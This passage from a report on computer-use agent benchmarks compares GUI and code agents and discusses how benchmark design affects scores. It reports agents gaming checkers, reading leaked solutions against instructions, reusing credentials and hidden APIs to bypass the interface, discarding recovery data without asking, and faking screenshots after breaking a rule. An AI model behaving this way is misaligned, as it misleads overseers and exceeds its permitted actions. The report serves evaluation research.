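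The CLI agent passed 79.1% of the tasks and the vision agent passed 77.3%. The CLI agent averaged 14.3 steps per task, compared with 29.0 for the vision agent, because one command can make a file edit that would otherwise take a long series of clicks and screenshots.

| Application | CLI pass rate | Vision pass rate | CLI steps | Vision steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
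| VS Code (code editor) | 82.6% | 72.7% | 7.0 | 13.8 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4% | 82.6% | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| VLC (media player) | 76.5% | 70.6% | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Chrome (browser) | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| Thunderbird (mail) | 73.3% | 78.6% | 19.7 | 27.9 |
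| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The CLI agent's largest lead was in GIMP, even though GIMP is an image editor. Many simple edits, such as filling a background with one colour, are easier to do in code than with a mouse. VS Code also suits the CLI agent because it accepts typed commands and keeps its settings in text files.

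The vision agent did better in Writer. One reason may be that some Writer tasks depend on information that exists only in the open program. In a task that XLANG Lab describes, the user wants a picture inserted "to where my cursor is located". The setup places the cursor on the ninth line of the open document, and a script that reads only the saved file can't find the cursor.

These differences between applications are based on very few tasks. The GIMP rates are consistent with 15 and 11 passes out of 26 tasks, and the Writer rates with 18 and 20 out of 23. The Thunderbird rates are consistent with 11 passes out of 15 for the CLI agent and 11 out of 14 for the vision agent, so the apparent five-point gap may come from one task that is missing from the vision results.

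The pattern is clearer in the step counts. Code saved the most steps in spreadsheets and in tasks that span several applications, and Epoch AI found that these kinds of task also need the most clicks and keystrokes. Code saved few steps in Chrome, where the CLI agent still had to work through web pages one at a time. The two agents' steps aren't quite the same unit, however, because Li and colleagues counted calls to the model for one and turns at the computer for the other.

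The CLI agent reached Chrome through a programming interface that lets code read a page's structure and operate the page. This gave it much more access than a bare terminal would, and many real machines would not offer it. That access probably explains why the agent passed so many more tasks than the 45% in Epoch AI's estimate, which considered terminal commands and Python scripts.

Another copy of GPT-5.5 judged both agents in place of OSWorld's own checkers. It had access to the virtual machine, the trajectory and the official success criteria, and it accepted any route that achieved what the user wanted. This makes the comparison between the two agents fairer, but neither figure is an official OSWorld score. The judge accepted some LibreOffice results that the official checkers missed and rejected some GIMP results that they would have passed. Li and colleagues checked its reasoning by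 hand and found one bias, which was that on impossible tasks it could fail a vision agent that had refused correctly but only showed its refusal on the screen. That bias alone could account for the CLI agent's lead, since the overall gap of 1.8 points is six or seven tasks and OSWorld has about 30 impossible ones.

It is therefore safest to treat the two results as equal. But they come from one model at a medium reasoning setting, and a model with weaker vision or weaker coding could show a large gap in either direction. Results were also close on the harder OSWorld 2.0. In *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used terminal commands, with screenshots only on request, and fully completed 27.6% of the tasks, against 27.3% for the official result.

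The two GPT-5.5 agents had equal totals but may have passed different tasks. The CLI agent passed 79.1% of OSWorld, so at least that share did not require seeing the screen, given this model and these tools. At most 20.9% were tasks that only the vision agent could pass. If *w* is 0.791, a total of 77.3% is consistent with any pass rate from 0 to 100% on the remaining tasks. Even Claude Fable 5's total of 86.0% would guarantee a pass rate of only about 33% on them. This reading is extreme because it assumes an agent with the same browser access and combines results scored in two different ways, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on an agent's tools.

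The vision agent's score of 77.3% is still some evidence of GUI skill. The agent had only a mouse, a keyboard and screenshots, so it must have operated the programs rather well unless it did much of its work by typing into a terminal window.

### High scores without doing the tasks

Both of those agents did what the user asked, but an agent can also score well on OSWorld without doing so. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that exploited weaknesses in how benchmarks award scores. It scored 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task, slightly above the 72.36% that people scored by doing the tasks. The agent's OSWorld score was its lowest on the eight benchmarks in the study. It scored 100% on six of the others and about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants.

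These are grader exploits, as this report uses the term. An exploited pass is not evidence of GUI skill or, unlike a scripted pass, of a finished task. The calculation above also fails when agents can use exploits, because it assumes that they can pass the remaining 55% of tasks only by using the GUI.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley used a coding agent to search ten benchmarks for flaws and build a working exploit for each. The exploits had to run the benchmarks in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a test. On nine of the ten, including OSWorld, the exploit was scored as passing almost every task. OSWorld's main weakness was that its scoring relied on information the agent could influence.

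The flaws in OSWorld were fairly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch the benchmark, then let the auditor attack it again. Within three rounds the auditor could no longer find a working exploit, although another attacker might. Repairs were much less effective on benchmarks that run the agent and the scoring program in the same environment, which OSWorld mostly avoids.

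Both studies were deliberate attempts to break the benchmarks, so they show that exploits are possible but not whether the systems on the leaderboard used them. Outsiders can look for exploits in the published trajectories of verified runs, but they could not detect one from the score alone.

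## What agents do when both the screen and code are available

In the GPT-5.5 comparison, one copy of the model worked in code without screenshots and the other worked from the screen. An agent on an ordinary desktop can usually use either method, so its score also depends on which it chooses.

The most detailed evidence on how agents choose between the screen and code comes from OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab's successor to OSWorld. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classified how four models tried to solve the tasks. GPT-5.5 worked mostly through code and Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort fairly evenly between code and the screen, but their scores were almost the same.

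### Long workflows with a final-state check

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows, with a median completion time of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading the reimbursement policy, finding receipts in an email inbox, comparing them with bank charges, looking up the employee number in an earlier claim and filling in a form on an old-fashioned portal. The benchmark uses 31 self-hosted websites, most of them imitations of real services, so that the pages don't change between tests.

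Yuan and colleagues describe their benchmark as mainly a test of GUI operation. They contrast it with Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, in which only 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool.

The grading still depends on the final state. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, each worth part of the score, and an agent completes a task only if it satisfies all of them. In a talk summarised in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan, one of the project's leaders, confirmed that the scorer does not check the intermediate steps.

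The team audited the tasks before release. A coding agent wrote tests for each checker, two people independently completed each task, and several leading models attempted it while reviewers looked for loopholes. For example, a checker for the shortest walking route might check only the waypoints and accept a driving route. The reviewers also looked for correct work that a checker would reject.

These audits test whether an agent can get credit without satisfying the user's request, so they give no reason to exclude a script that does satisfy it. The team was stricter with tasks based on video tutorials. Yuan said it dropped those that an agent could solve without the GUI, as a good programmer could in the 3D program Blender.

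The agents saw screenshots and acted with a simulated mouse and keyboard, but they could still use code by typing into a terminal, a program's built-in Python console or the browser's address bar.

### The routes four models took

Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 used 78% of its "budget" on code, files and APIs (application programming interfaces, which let programs send each other commands). Opus 4.7 used about 37% of its budget on these and about the same share on the GUI.

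Their appendix sorts whole runs by dominant strategy, with one run per model on each of the 108 tasks:

| Dominant strategy | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, APIs or files | 77 | 15 | 18 | 14 |
| GUI | 5 | 29 | 15 | 12 |
| A deliberate mixture | 22 | 51 | 67 | 36 |
| Searching and retrying | 3 | 13 | 8 | 46 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts differ slightly from the percentages. By the counts, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code in 71% of its runs rather than 78%, and nearly half of Opus 4.7's runs mixed code and GUI use. But GPT-5.5 used code far more than Opus 4.7 in both tallies. Every model made meaningful use of code. Opus 4.7, which used the GUI most, did so in 82 of its 108 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 103.

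Yuan and colleagues caution that a single run per model supports only "descriptive patterns rather than causal comparisons", because the models differ in ability as well as strategy. For example, they suggest that wavering between code and the GUI causes failure, but MiniMax M3, which wavered most, was also the weakest of the four models, so its low ability may explain both the wavering and the failures. The labels are another weakness, because GPT-5.5 assigned them from summaries of the runs, including its own, although people then checked them.

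Even so, the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is a real example of the problem illustrated by the hypothetical agents A and B. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 108 tasks, Opus 4.7 completed 15 of the 107 for which it had a score, and both had a mean partial score of 49.5%. Because GPT-5.5 tends to use code, it is also more likely to have typed some commands as the "vision agent" in the OSWorld comparison.

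### Passes that skip the challenge

Yuan and colleagues tagged each task with the difficulties it was supposed to pose, choosing from ten. One is reconciling several sources, and another is acting on a screen that keeps changing. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3, they then judged whether each run had really faced each difficulty, using three labels:

- *Handled*: the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, which may include a workaround consistent with the task.
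- *Blocked*: the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- *Untested*: the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it.

One task uses a copy of Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player must jump over obstacles at the right moment. This is very hard for an agent that takes a screenshot, thinks and then acts, because the screen has changed by the time it presses a key. GPT-5.5 added a script to the page that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. The run reached the passing score, and Yuan and colleagues labelled it Untested.

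That label seems right. The script is clever, but an agent with much slower reactions could have passed the same way, so the pass doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 can keep up with a moving screen.

Such passes can distort a breakdown of scores by skill. Of the six tasks tagged for continuously changing screens, GPT-5.5 completed three and Opus 4.7 completed two. This difference may not mean that GPT-5.5 is better at quick interaction, because two of its passes appear to be the dinosaur game and a hotel booking. It used code in both, in the booking to get past a moving obstacle. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the raw scores without the labels.

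The labels don't completely separate GUI work from workarounds. A Handled run may include a workaround, and an Untested run may just have failed early. To find out how many passes relied on the GUI, someone would have to label the route each successful run took.

### Going around the visible interface

In the hotel task, the user wants the agent to open the booking page for Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris, and select the Deluxe Suite, and the user will enter the personal details. A promotional pop-up drifts around the imitation travel site, so an agent that aims at the close button tends to click where the button used to be.

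After repeated trouble with the pop-up and some unresponsive buttons, GPT-5.5 typed JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, into the address bar to display the site's source code. There it found the internal addresses that the site uses to open a hotel or a checkout. It sent a request for the Deluxe Suite to one of them, using the browser's logged-in session. Finally, it wrote out a checkout address by hand, with the hotel, room, dates and price already in it. The page showed the right room, and the run received full marks. (The internal addresses contained the text "task052", which was a fairly plain hint that the site existed for a test.)

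Yuan and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because the visible controls limit what the agent does on the user's behalf. Whether or not it was misconduct, the agent passed without doing the part of the task that was difficult for a GUI user.

In the 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in 72 runs (33%) and extracted hidden application state in 30 (14%). The totals below count each run once, even if it showed several kinds of behaviour.

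| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden browser state | 14 | 14 |
| Read an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| **Any extraction of hidden state** | **16** | **14** |
| Changed the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a hidden API | 6 | 3 |
| Reused session credentials | 7 | 5 |
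| **Any bypass of the visible interface** | **27** | **45** |

Opus 4.7 has more bypasses than GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 used much more code, because the category is broad. Most of Opus 4.7's cases involve changes to the system environment, and both models also forced programs to close. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and then discarded the program's recovery data without asking the user. That was reckless, but it isn't a way to complete a task without the GUI.

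The hotel booking is more like changing an application's internal state, using hidden APIs or reusing credentials. The counts in the table imply that GPT-5.5 did at least one of these three things in 10 to 19 runs, and Opus 4.7 in 5 to 9. These are ranges because one run can appear in several rows. On this narrower measure, GPT-5.5 has the higher count, as its general preference for code would suggest.

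So the 33% doesn't estimate how many passes came from workarounds. It includes behaviour that has little to do with avoiding the GUI, and it leaves out most ordinary scripting. If the bypass and completion counts describe the same runs, at least 43 of the 72 runs with a bypass also left the task incomplete, because the two models completed only 29 tasks between them.

### When the code route fails

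One reason for the low completion rate is that some shortcuts produce a result that looks right but lacks something the task requires.

In Task 035, an accountant wants the agent to fill in a purchase order workbook according to a manager's messages. The rules change while the agent is working, such as when the manager raises the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML, the structured text inside the file, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. If the spreadsheet program enforces that protection, someone typing in the row would have seen a warning that a script editing the XML doesn't get.

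Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the interface, which kept the workbook's structure intact. It still missed one of the late approvals, so it failed too.

Task 058 requires a Morph transition, in which objects on one slide move and change shape to become those on the next. GPT-5.5 watched the tutorial and correctly identified the effects it needed, but then imitated the movement with a series of picture frames. The checker tested for editable objects in the presentation. A user would presumably care about this too, because an animation made of finished pictures is hard to adjust. Opus 4.7 searched the presentation program's menus and also ended up with pictures.

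These failures suggest that checking more of the outcome can prevent some workarounds, even without a rule about which method the agent uses. The pivot-table checker in the original OSWorld did not check the merged cells and blank lines, so a script could pass without getting them right. If a checker covers the protected rows and the structure of the slides, a script has to get those right to pass.

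But this protection is limited, because an agent that knows the file format well enough could write the correct slide objects from a script and pass. Yuan and colleagues mention that agents can complete another task, number 100, either through the GUI or by editing the state directly. Richer checks therefore stop crude scripts more reliably than well-made ones, and they will probably stop fewer scripts as models improve. Each added condition also makes a check more likely to reject acceptable work.

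An agent can also replace the GUI with code and still need vision. In one task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants every spider in a 19-second game video covered in black. Opus 4.7 soon gave up on the video editor and wrote a script that drew 14 black boxes at chosen times and places. It still had to look at frames from the video to find the spiders. About eight seconds into the video, it covered the wrong half of the picture, and it finished with a partial score of 0.69. The run tests the model's vision but not its ability to operate a video editor.

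In other cases, the screen and the code behind it conflict. Snorkel AI describes a task in which the user wants two adjacent concert seats. The seats look adjacent on the seating chart but are not adjacent in the page's HTML, so the agent has to notice this and decide which to trust.

### Scores since June

In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, maintains a leaderboard on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. By December 5, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led that leaderboard with 44.3% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second, with 39.3% completed.

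Progress has clearly been fast, but its size is uncertain. The same leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5, with the same reasoning effort and tool setting, that has a completion rate of only 31.4%. The 13-point gap may be due to a change in the benchmark. According to the tracker Steel.dev, the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, and Yuan and colleagues advise comparing scores only within a single release.

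Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev, these are partial scores on a subset of the tasks. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of tasks, but Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run.

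None of these figures shows whether an agent used the screen or code. The "Approach" column on Snorkel AI's leaderboard records only whether an agent could send several actions at once. Epoch AI keeps each run's reasoning and tool settings with its copy of the results, but the tool settings show only what an agent could do, not what it did.

### Agents with separate tools for the GUI and code

Some newer systems use both the screen and code by design. One is *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which was built to keep agents on track during long tasks. It divides the work among three roles, which can all use the same model. A manager chooses the next subtask and assigns it to either a GUI executor or a CLI executor. The GUI executor has screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, while the CLI executor can run commands and edit files. After each subtask, an auditor with read-only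 access inspects the machine and reports what has actually changed.

With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the system completed nine OSWorld 2.0 tasks (8.3%), compared with three (2.8%) in the model's official run. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from seven completed tasks to twelve.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gains to better management of the task, and they have good evidence for this elsewhere. On WeaveBench's mixed GUI and code tasks, the pass rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7% when they added the new layer around the same coding agent, using the same model. It also rose on a benchmark that uses only the command line.

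On OSWorld 2.0, however, the two runs differed in several ways. The official run used screenshots and took one action at a time. The new run had a separate command-line executor as well as the manager and auditor, and it produced about 3.6 times as many output tokens. Better management probably helped, but the extra access to code and extra computation may account for some of the rise from three tasks to nine.

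Claude Sonnet 4.6 also has an official score of 8.3%, but it worked without a separate command-line executor, so the tie is not evidence that the two models operate a GUI equally well. The manager assigns every subtask to one executor or the other, so the system's logs could show which parts of each pass used the GUI, and a leaderboard could publish that next to the score.

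## Limiting the actions an agent may take

If a score is supposed to reflect GUI skill, the most direct remedy is to let agents use only the GUI. Testers can try to enforce this by removing the agent's tool for running code or by telling the agent not to use code. Or they can let every agent work as it likes and rank those with code tools separately.

### Removing the code tool

An agent can't call a tool that its harness doesn't offer. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this limit by running each model twice on the same 244 OSWorld tasks, once with only screen actions and once with an added tool for typed commands. OSWorld's own checkers graded both runs.

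| Model | Screen actions only | With command tool | Extra tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 3 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on mixed runs | 23.4% | 40.2% | 41 |

The three large models scored only slightly lower without the tool. The 244 tasks exclude those that involve the operating system or several applications, so the effect on the full benchmark could differ. In the runs with the tool, the models were also told where the task's file was, which may account for some of the small gains. With the tool, GPT-5.5 passed four more spreadsheet tasks but three fewer GIMP tasks, and these changes partly offset each other in its total.

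A small difference could mean that the model can do nearly everything by mouse that it can do with commands. It could also mean that the model kept using code by opening a terminal window, as some models in Epoch AI's review apparently did. A tester could uninstall the terminal, but some OSWorld tasks need it, and the model could still run code in a browser's developer console or an office program's macro editor.

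The last row of the table is for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that Shi and colleagues trained on 4,923 successful runs in which a larger model could use both the screen and commands. The training raised its OSWorld score by 15.6 points with the command tool but by only 1.7 points without it. A reader who saw only the higher score might think the model had become much better at operating programs, but nearly all the gain depended on typed commands. A restricted run can therefore be informative even if it lowers most models' scores by only a few tasks.

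### Forbidding code by instruction

A tester can also leave the machine unchanged and write the restriction into the prompt. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing GUI and CLI agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications, including the audio editor Audacity and the 3D design program FreeCAD. Both types of agent had the same goals, starting states and final-state checkers.

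Most of the tasks came from an earlier benchmark whose instructions described GUI steps. The team rewrote them to describe only the desired result, removed tasks that made sense in only one interface, and added others to balance the set. People then checked that an agent could complete each task through either interface.

The GUI agents saw screenshots and could click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts. Their prompt required them to make every change through the program's visible interface. It banned terminals, scripting consoles, developer consoles and macro editors, "even if accessed through the GUI". This rules out opening a terminal on screen, which an agent might still be able to do if a tester only removed its command-line tool. Such a rule also has to separate allowed GUI actions from banned ones. A spreadsheet formula is a small piece of code, but it is also ordinary spreadsheet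 use, so the rule presumably allows it while banning a macro that does the same thing.

The CLI agents were restricted just as strictly, and could change files only through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for desktop programs. Its developers call these commands skills. The agents could use the shell to find and run the commands and to inspect files, but they couldn't edit anything with Python or other general tools. Their prompt included an instruction to declare a task infeasible if no command could do it.

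The best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best CLI agent was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with 48.2%. That comparison understates the gap, because GPT-5.5 is the newer model and worked only through the CLI. Three models worked both ways, and all three did far worse with commands:

| Model | GUI | CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
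| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs from the best agent of each kind to find out why they failed. In 93.8% of the CLI failures, the main problem was a command that was missing or didn't work as documented. One task required new labels for four objects in a FreeCAD file, but the command tool couldn't read FreeCAD's own file format, so the agent gave up. In another task, GUI agents added chapter labels to an audio file through Audacity's menus, but the available commands couldn't create them reliably.

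The GUI failures had more to do with the agent, which made mistakes in carrying out a sequence of steps in 61.3% of them and couldn't find the right control in 38.7%. When asked to draw a four-page diagram, GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished, while CLI agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly.

To test whether the GUI failures happened because the agent didn't know the program well enough, the team gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions, including menu paths, for 176 tasks. Its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, although it worked about 20% faster. Not knowing the right menu evidently wasn't the main obstacle. This is encouraging if a restricted test is meant to measure how well an agent operates a GUI rather than how well it remembers the manual.

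### Repairing the missing commands

Because so many CLI failures came from the commands, Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands and ran GPT-5.5 again. To make the repairs, they first had GPT-5.5 compare the code of the commands with the code of the checkers. It judged that existing commands could reliably produce the required state for only 37.6% of the conditions that the checkers could test. It then added or repaired commands until they covered every condition, and tested the results with the real checkers.

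With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 passed 305 tasks (69.3%), up from 212. The table compares both CLI results with those of the best GUI agent.

| Type of work | GUI (GPT-5.4) | CLI, original (GPT-5.5) | CLI, repaired (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
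| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Games | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Average time per task | 456 s | 188 s | 163 s |

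The 69.3% is an upper bound on what better commands could have done for this agent, because the repairs drew on the checkers' own requirements. A developer who writes commands for real users doesn't know in advance which settings and objects will matter, and would miss some. The tests after the repairs used the same checkers, so they don't show whether the new commands would work on other tasks. A more capable model could still score higher with the same commands.

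Even complete coverage only means that a suitable command exists. GPT-5.5 still had to find and combine the right commands, and it failed 135 tasks. It did slightly worse than before on documents (by about three tasks) and spreadsheets (by about two), but these drops may be due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that the original commands were poor. In *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026), an agent using CLI-Anything completed 17.4% of 368 desktop tasks. It completed 68.5% when it wrote code for the programs' own programming interfaces, and 72.3% when it used a new set of commands that the researchers had generated automatically. The 48.2% therefore reflects one set of commands and is not a general measure of how well agents work without a screen.

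### Why the CLI agent did better on OSWorld

These results seem to conflict with the OSWorld rerun by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 did about as well from the command line as from the screen. Most of the conflict probably comes from two different meanings of "CLI". In the rerun, the agent could write any code it liked, edit files directly and control the browser through a programming interface. The agents in the matched study could do none of this and had to rely on the commands supplied. The difference is especially clear on web tasks, where the restricted agent passed 35.3% even after the repairs, while the unrestricted one passed 72.5% of OSWorld's Chrome tasks. (The tasks and the grading also differed.)

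But freedom to write code doesn't always close the gap. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark from which the matched study took most of its tasks, compares the two kinds of agent on 343 tasks suitable for both. The CLI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, could edit files and run scripts, but it still had a lower pass rate than either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the GUI, which passed 75.2% and 73.0%. It was much faster, averaging 141 seconds per task compared with 288 and 622. The results may differ from those on OSWorld because of the choice of programs, since scripts work best when good software libraries exist for the file format, as they do for spreadsheets.

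### Whether agents obey the rules

A prompt can't block an agent's access to a terminal, so the matched comparison depends on agents following their instructions, which they don't always do. In a WeaveBench task that required using a particular panel in a word processor, GPT-5.5 acknowledged in its reasoning that the task ruled out direct command-line access. It then changed the document with code and supplied false screenshots. Li and colleagues gave the run a score of zero.

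Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how well instructions work across 89 coding and terminal tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the agent could reach, and software recorded any access to them. This means that the rates don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a trajectory. They ran five models on every task under five conditions:

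- *No instruction*: the original task prompt.
- *L0*: a warning that the environment may contain a vulnerability that allows an unintended solution, which the agent should avoid.
- *L1*: a warning that the environment may contain an information leak.
- *L2*: an instruction not to access files with solutions or tests.
- *L3*: an instruction not to read that particular folder.

The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the files.

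| Model | No instruction | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, the general warning at L0 roughly halved the rate of file access, and more specific instructions brought it close to zero. GLM-5.2 stayed near 4% at the two most specific levels (three runs at L2 and four at L3). Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It accessed the files in more than half of its runs after either general warning, and in 14 of 86 runs even when the prompt named the folder.

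A model with no recorded violations in 89 runs could still break the rule about 3% of the time. The rates are also lower bounds on reward hacking, because the software recorded only access to the planted files. However, not every access in the first column was a clear violation. Roth and colleagues describe the notice in the folder as a sign not to explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one run without an instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it.

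Roth and colleagues regard L0 as the most realistic level, because a designer can't name a flaw that nobody has discovered. A ban on code in a GUI benchmark is closer to L2 or L3, since the designer knows which route to exclude. The results therefore suggest that a rule naming terminals and scripting consoles could work fairly well, but that a vague request to complete the task as intended would be much less reliable. The exact wording also matters. In one L3 run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that although the rule forbade reading the files, another use of them might still be acceptable.

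These percentages may not carry over to GUI tasks, because an agent might be more willing to edit a user's spreadsheet with a script than to copy a leaked answer. Rates also vary widely between benchmarks. Four of the same models exploited at most 2% of the tasks on EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark, but 78–100% on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task's specification.

A GUI benchmark that relies on a ban should therefore check the trajectories and measure how often agents violate it. The violation rate limits how much rule-breaking can inflate the score. If an agent scores 70% and breaks the rule in 4.5% of its runs, it passed at least 65.5% of the tasks without breaking the rule, even if every violating run passed. At Gemini's L3 violation rate of 16.3%, that minimum would be 53.7%.

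### Ranking agents by their tools

The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard labels entries instead of restricting what agents may do. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard has labels for coding actions, access to the accessibility tree, and multiple attempts at each task. Models with none of these extras also appear in a separate table. In August 2026, six of the ten highest scores on the full leaderboard came from systems with coding actions, and none of the ten used an accessibility tree.

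The leaderboard also separates models from what Xie and colleagues call agentic frameworks, which organise one or more models into a structured workflow. The table for GUI-only models leaves out all of these frameworks, even those without a code channel, so readers have to filter the full leaderboard to compare every system that lacks a code channel.

Labels make comparisons fairer, but they don't isolate the effect of code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, which has a code channel. Pointer Agent also adds a framework around the model, so the leaderboard scores don't separate the effect of the code channel from that of the framework. Repeated attempts can also raise scores. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% with ten, with a code channel in both cases.

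Agents with the same tools can also use them differently. Shi and colleagues offered several models both screen actions and typed commands on their own set of 160 tasks. GPT-5.5 used commands for every recorded action, the specialised GUI model EvoCUA-8B used them for 3% of its actions, and the untrained Qwen3.5-9B never used them. A leaderboard that recorded only tool access would group all three together.

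### Restricted agents and the ones people use

One objection to restricted tests is that few people would choose to use an agent limited to the GUI. *OSWORLD 2.0* names Claude Cowork, Codex and OpenClaw as examples of deployed systems that browse the web, manage files, run code and operate desktop programs. Shi and colleagues argue that people also mix interfaces, using the GUI for things they need to see and commands for repetitive or precise operations. A ban on code may also be unfair to a model trained to combine the two, which could do worse under the ban than a model trained only to use the GUI.

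Zhou and colleagues accept that their results don't show what an unrestricted agent could achieve. But they argue that when an agent can freely combine screenshots, scripts and direct edits, it is hard to tell which of them produced a success. If the goal, starting state and checker stay the same and only the permitted actions change, a difference in results is much easier to explain.

That reply is convincing as long as the tester uses the result to answer a question about the interface. It is less convincing for the 59.1% and 48.2% figures themselves, which come from different models and depend on a poor set of commands. The comparisons within one model and the comparison before and after the repairs are better evidence. None of these figures would help much in predicting how useful Codex will be to someone who does not restrict its actions.

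A GUI-only rule also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. It would make some of OSWorld's terminal-only tasks pointless or contradictory. A tester would have to drop them, as Zhou and colleagues dropped tasks with no counterpart in the other interface. The remaining tasks would represent everyday computer use less well.

Shi and colleagues ran each agent both with and without code. Doing this roughly doubles the cost of testing, but evaluators don't have to choose between the two kinds of test, and customers can use the score from the one that matches their own machines.

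## Designing tasks that cannot be solved without the GUI

Designers can choose tasks that an agent can't complete with code alone, rather than banning code. The agent keeps every tool, so it works much as it would for a customer, and a pass implies that it used the screen. Such tasks are harder to find than one might expect.

### What ties a task to the screen

Some information exists only after a program has drawn it on the screen. For example, an emoji can be correct in a file but display incorrectly, and the error can be found only by looking. Other tasks, such as matching a colour or lining up a shape, require continuous manipulation, where each adjustment depends on the image the last one produced. Timing can also make a task depend on the screen, since a game keeps running while the agent thinks. Some programs have no scripting interface, or are available to the agent only as an image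 from a remote computer.

Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) developed the commands that the CLI agents in the matched study used. In *CLI-Anything*, they say that GUI control may still be necessary if a program hides its internal state, its operations have no equivalent commands, it can't produce its output without a display, or the pixels are the only evidence of the result. Much ordinary software meets none of these conditions. For example, a slide deck is a package of structured files, and many diagrams are stored as XML.

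Yang and colleagues argue that if a program can inspect a finished file, a program can often create it too. If a final-state checker can read a workbook, for example, then code can access the workbook's contents, and the agent may be able to use code to write what the checker reads.

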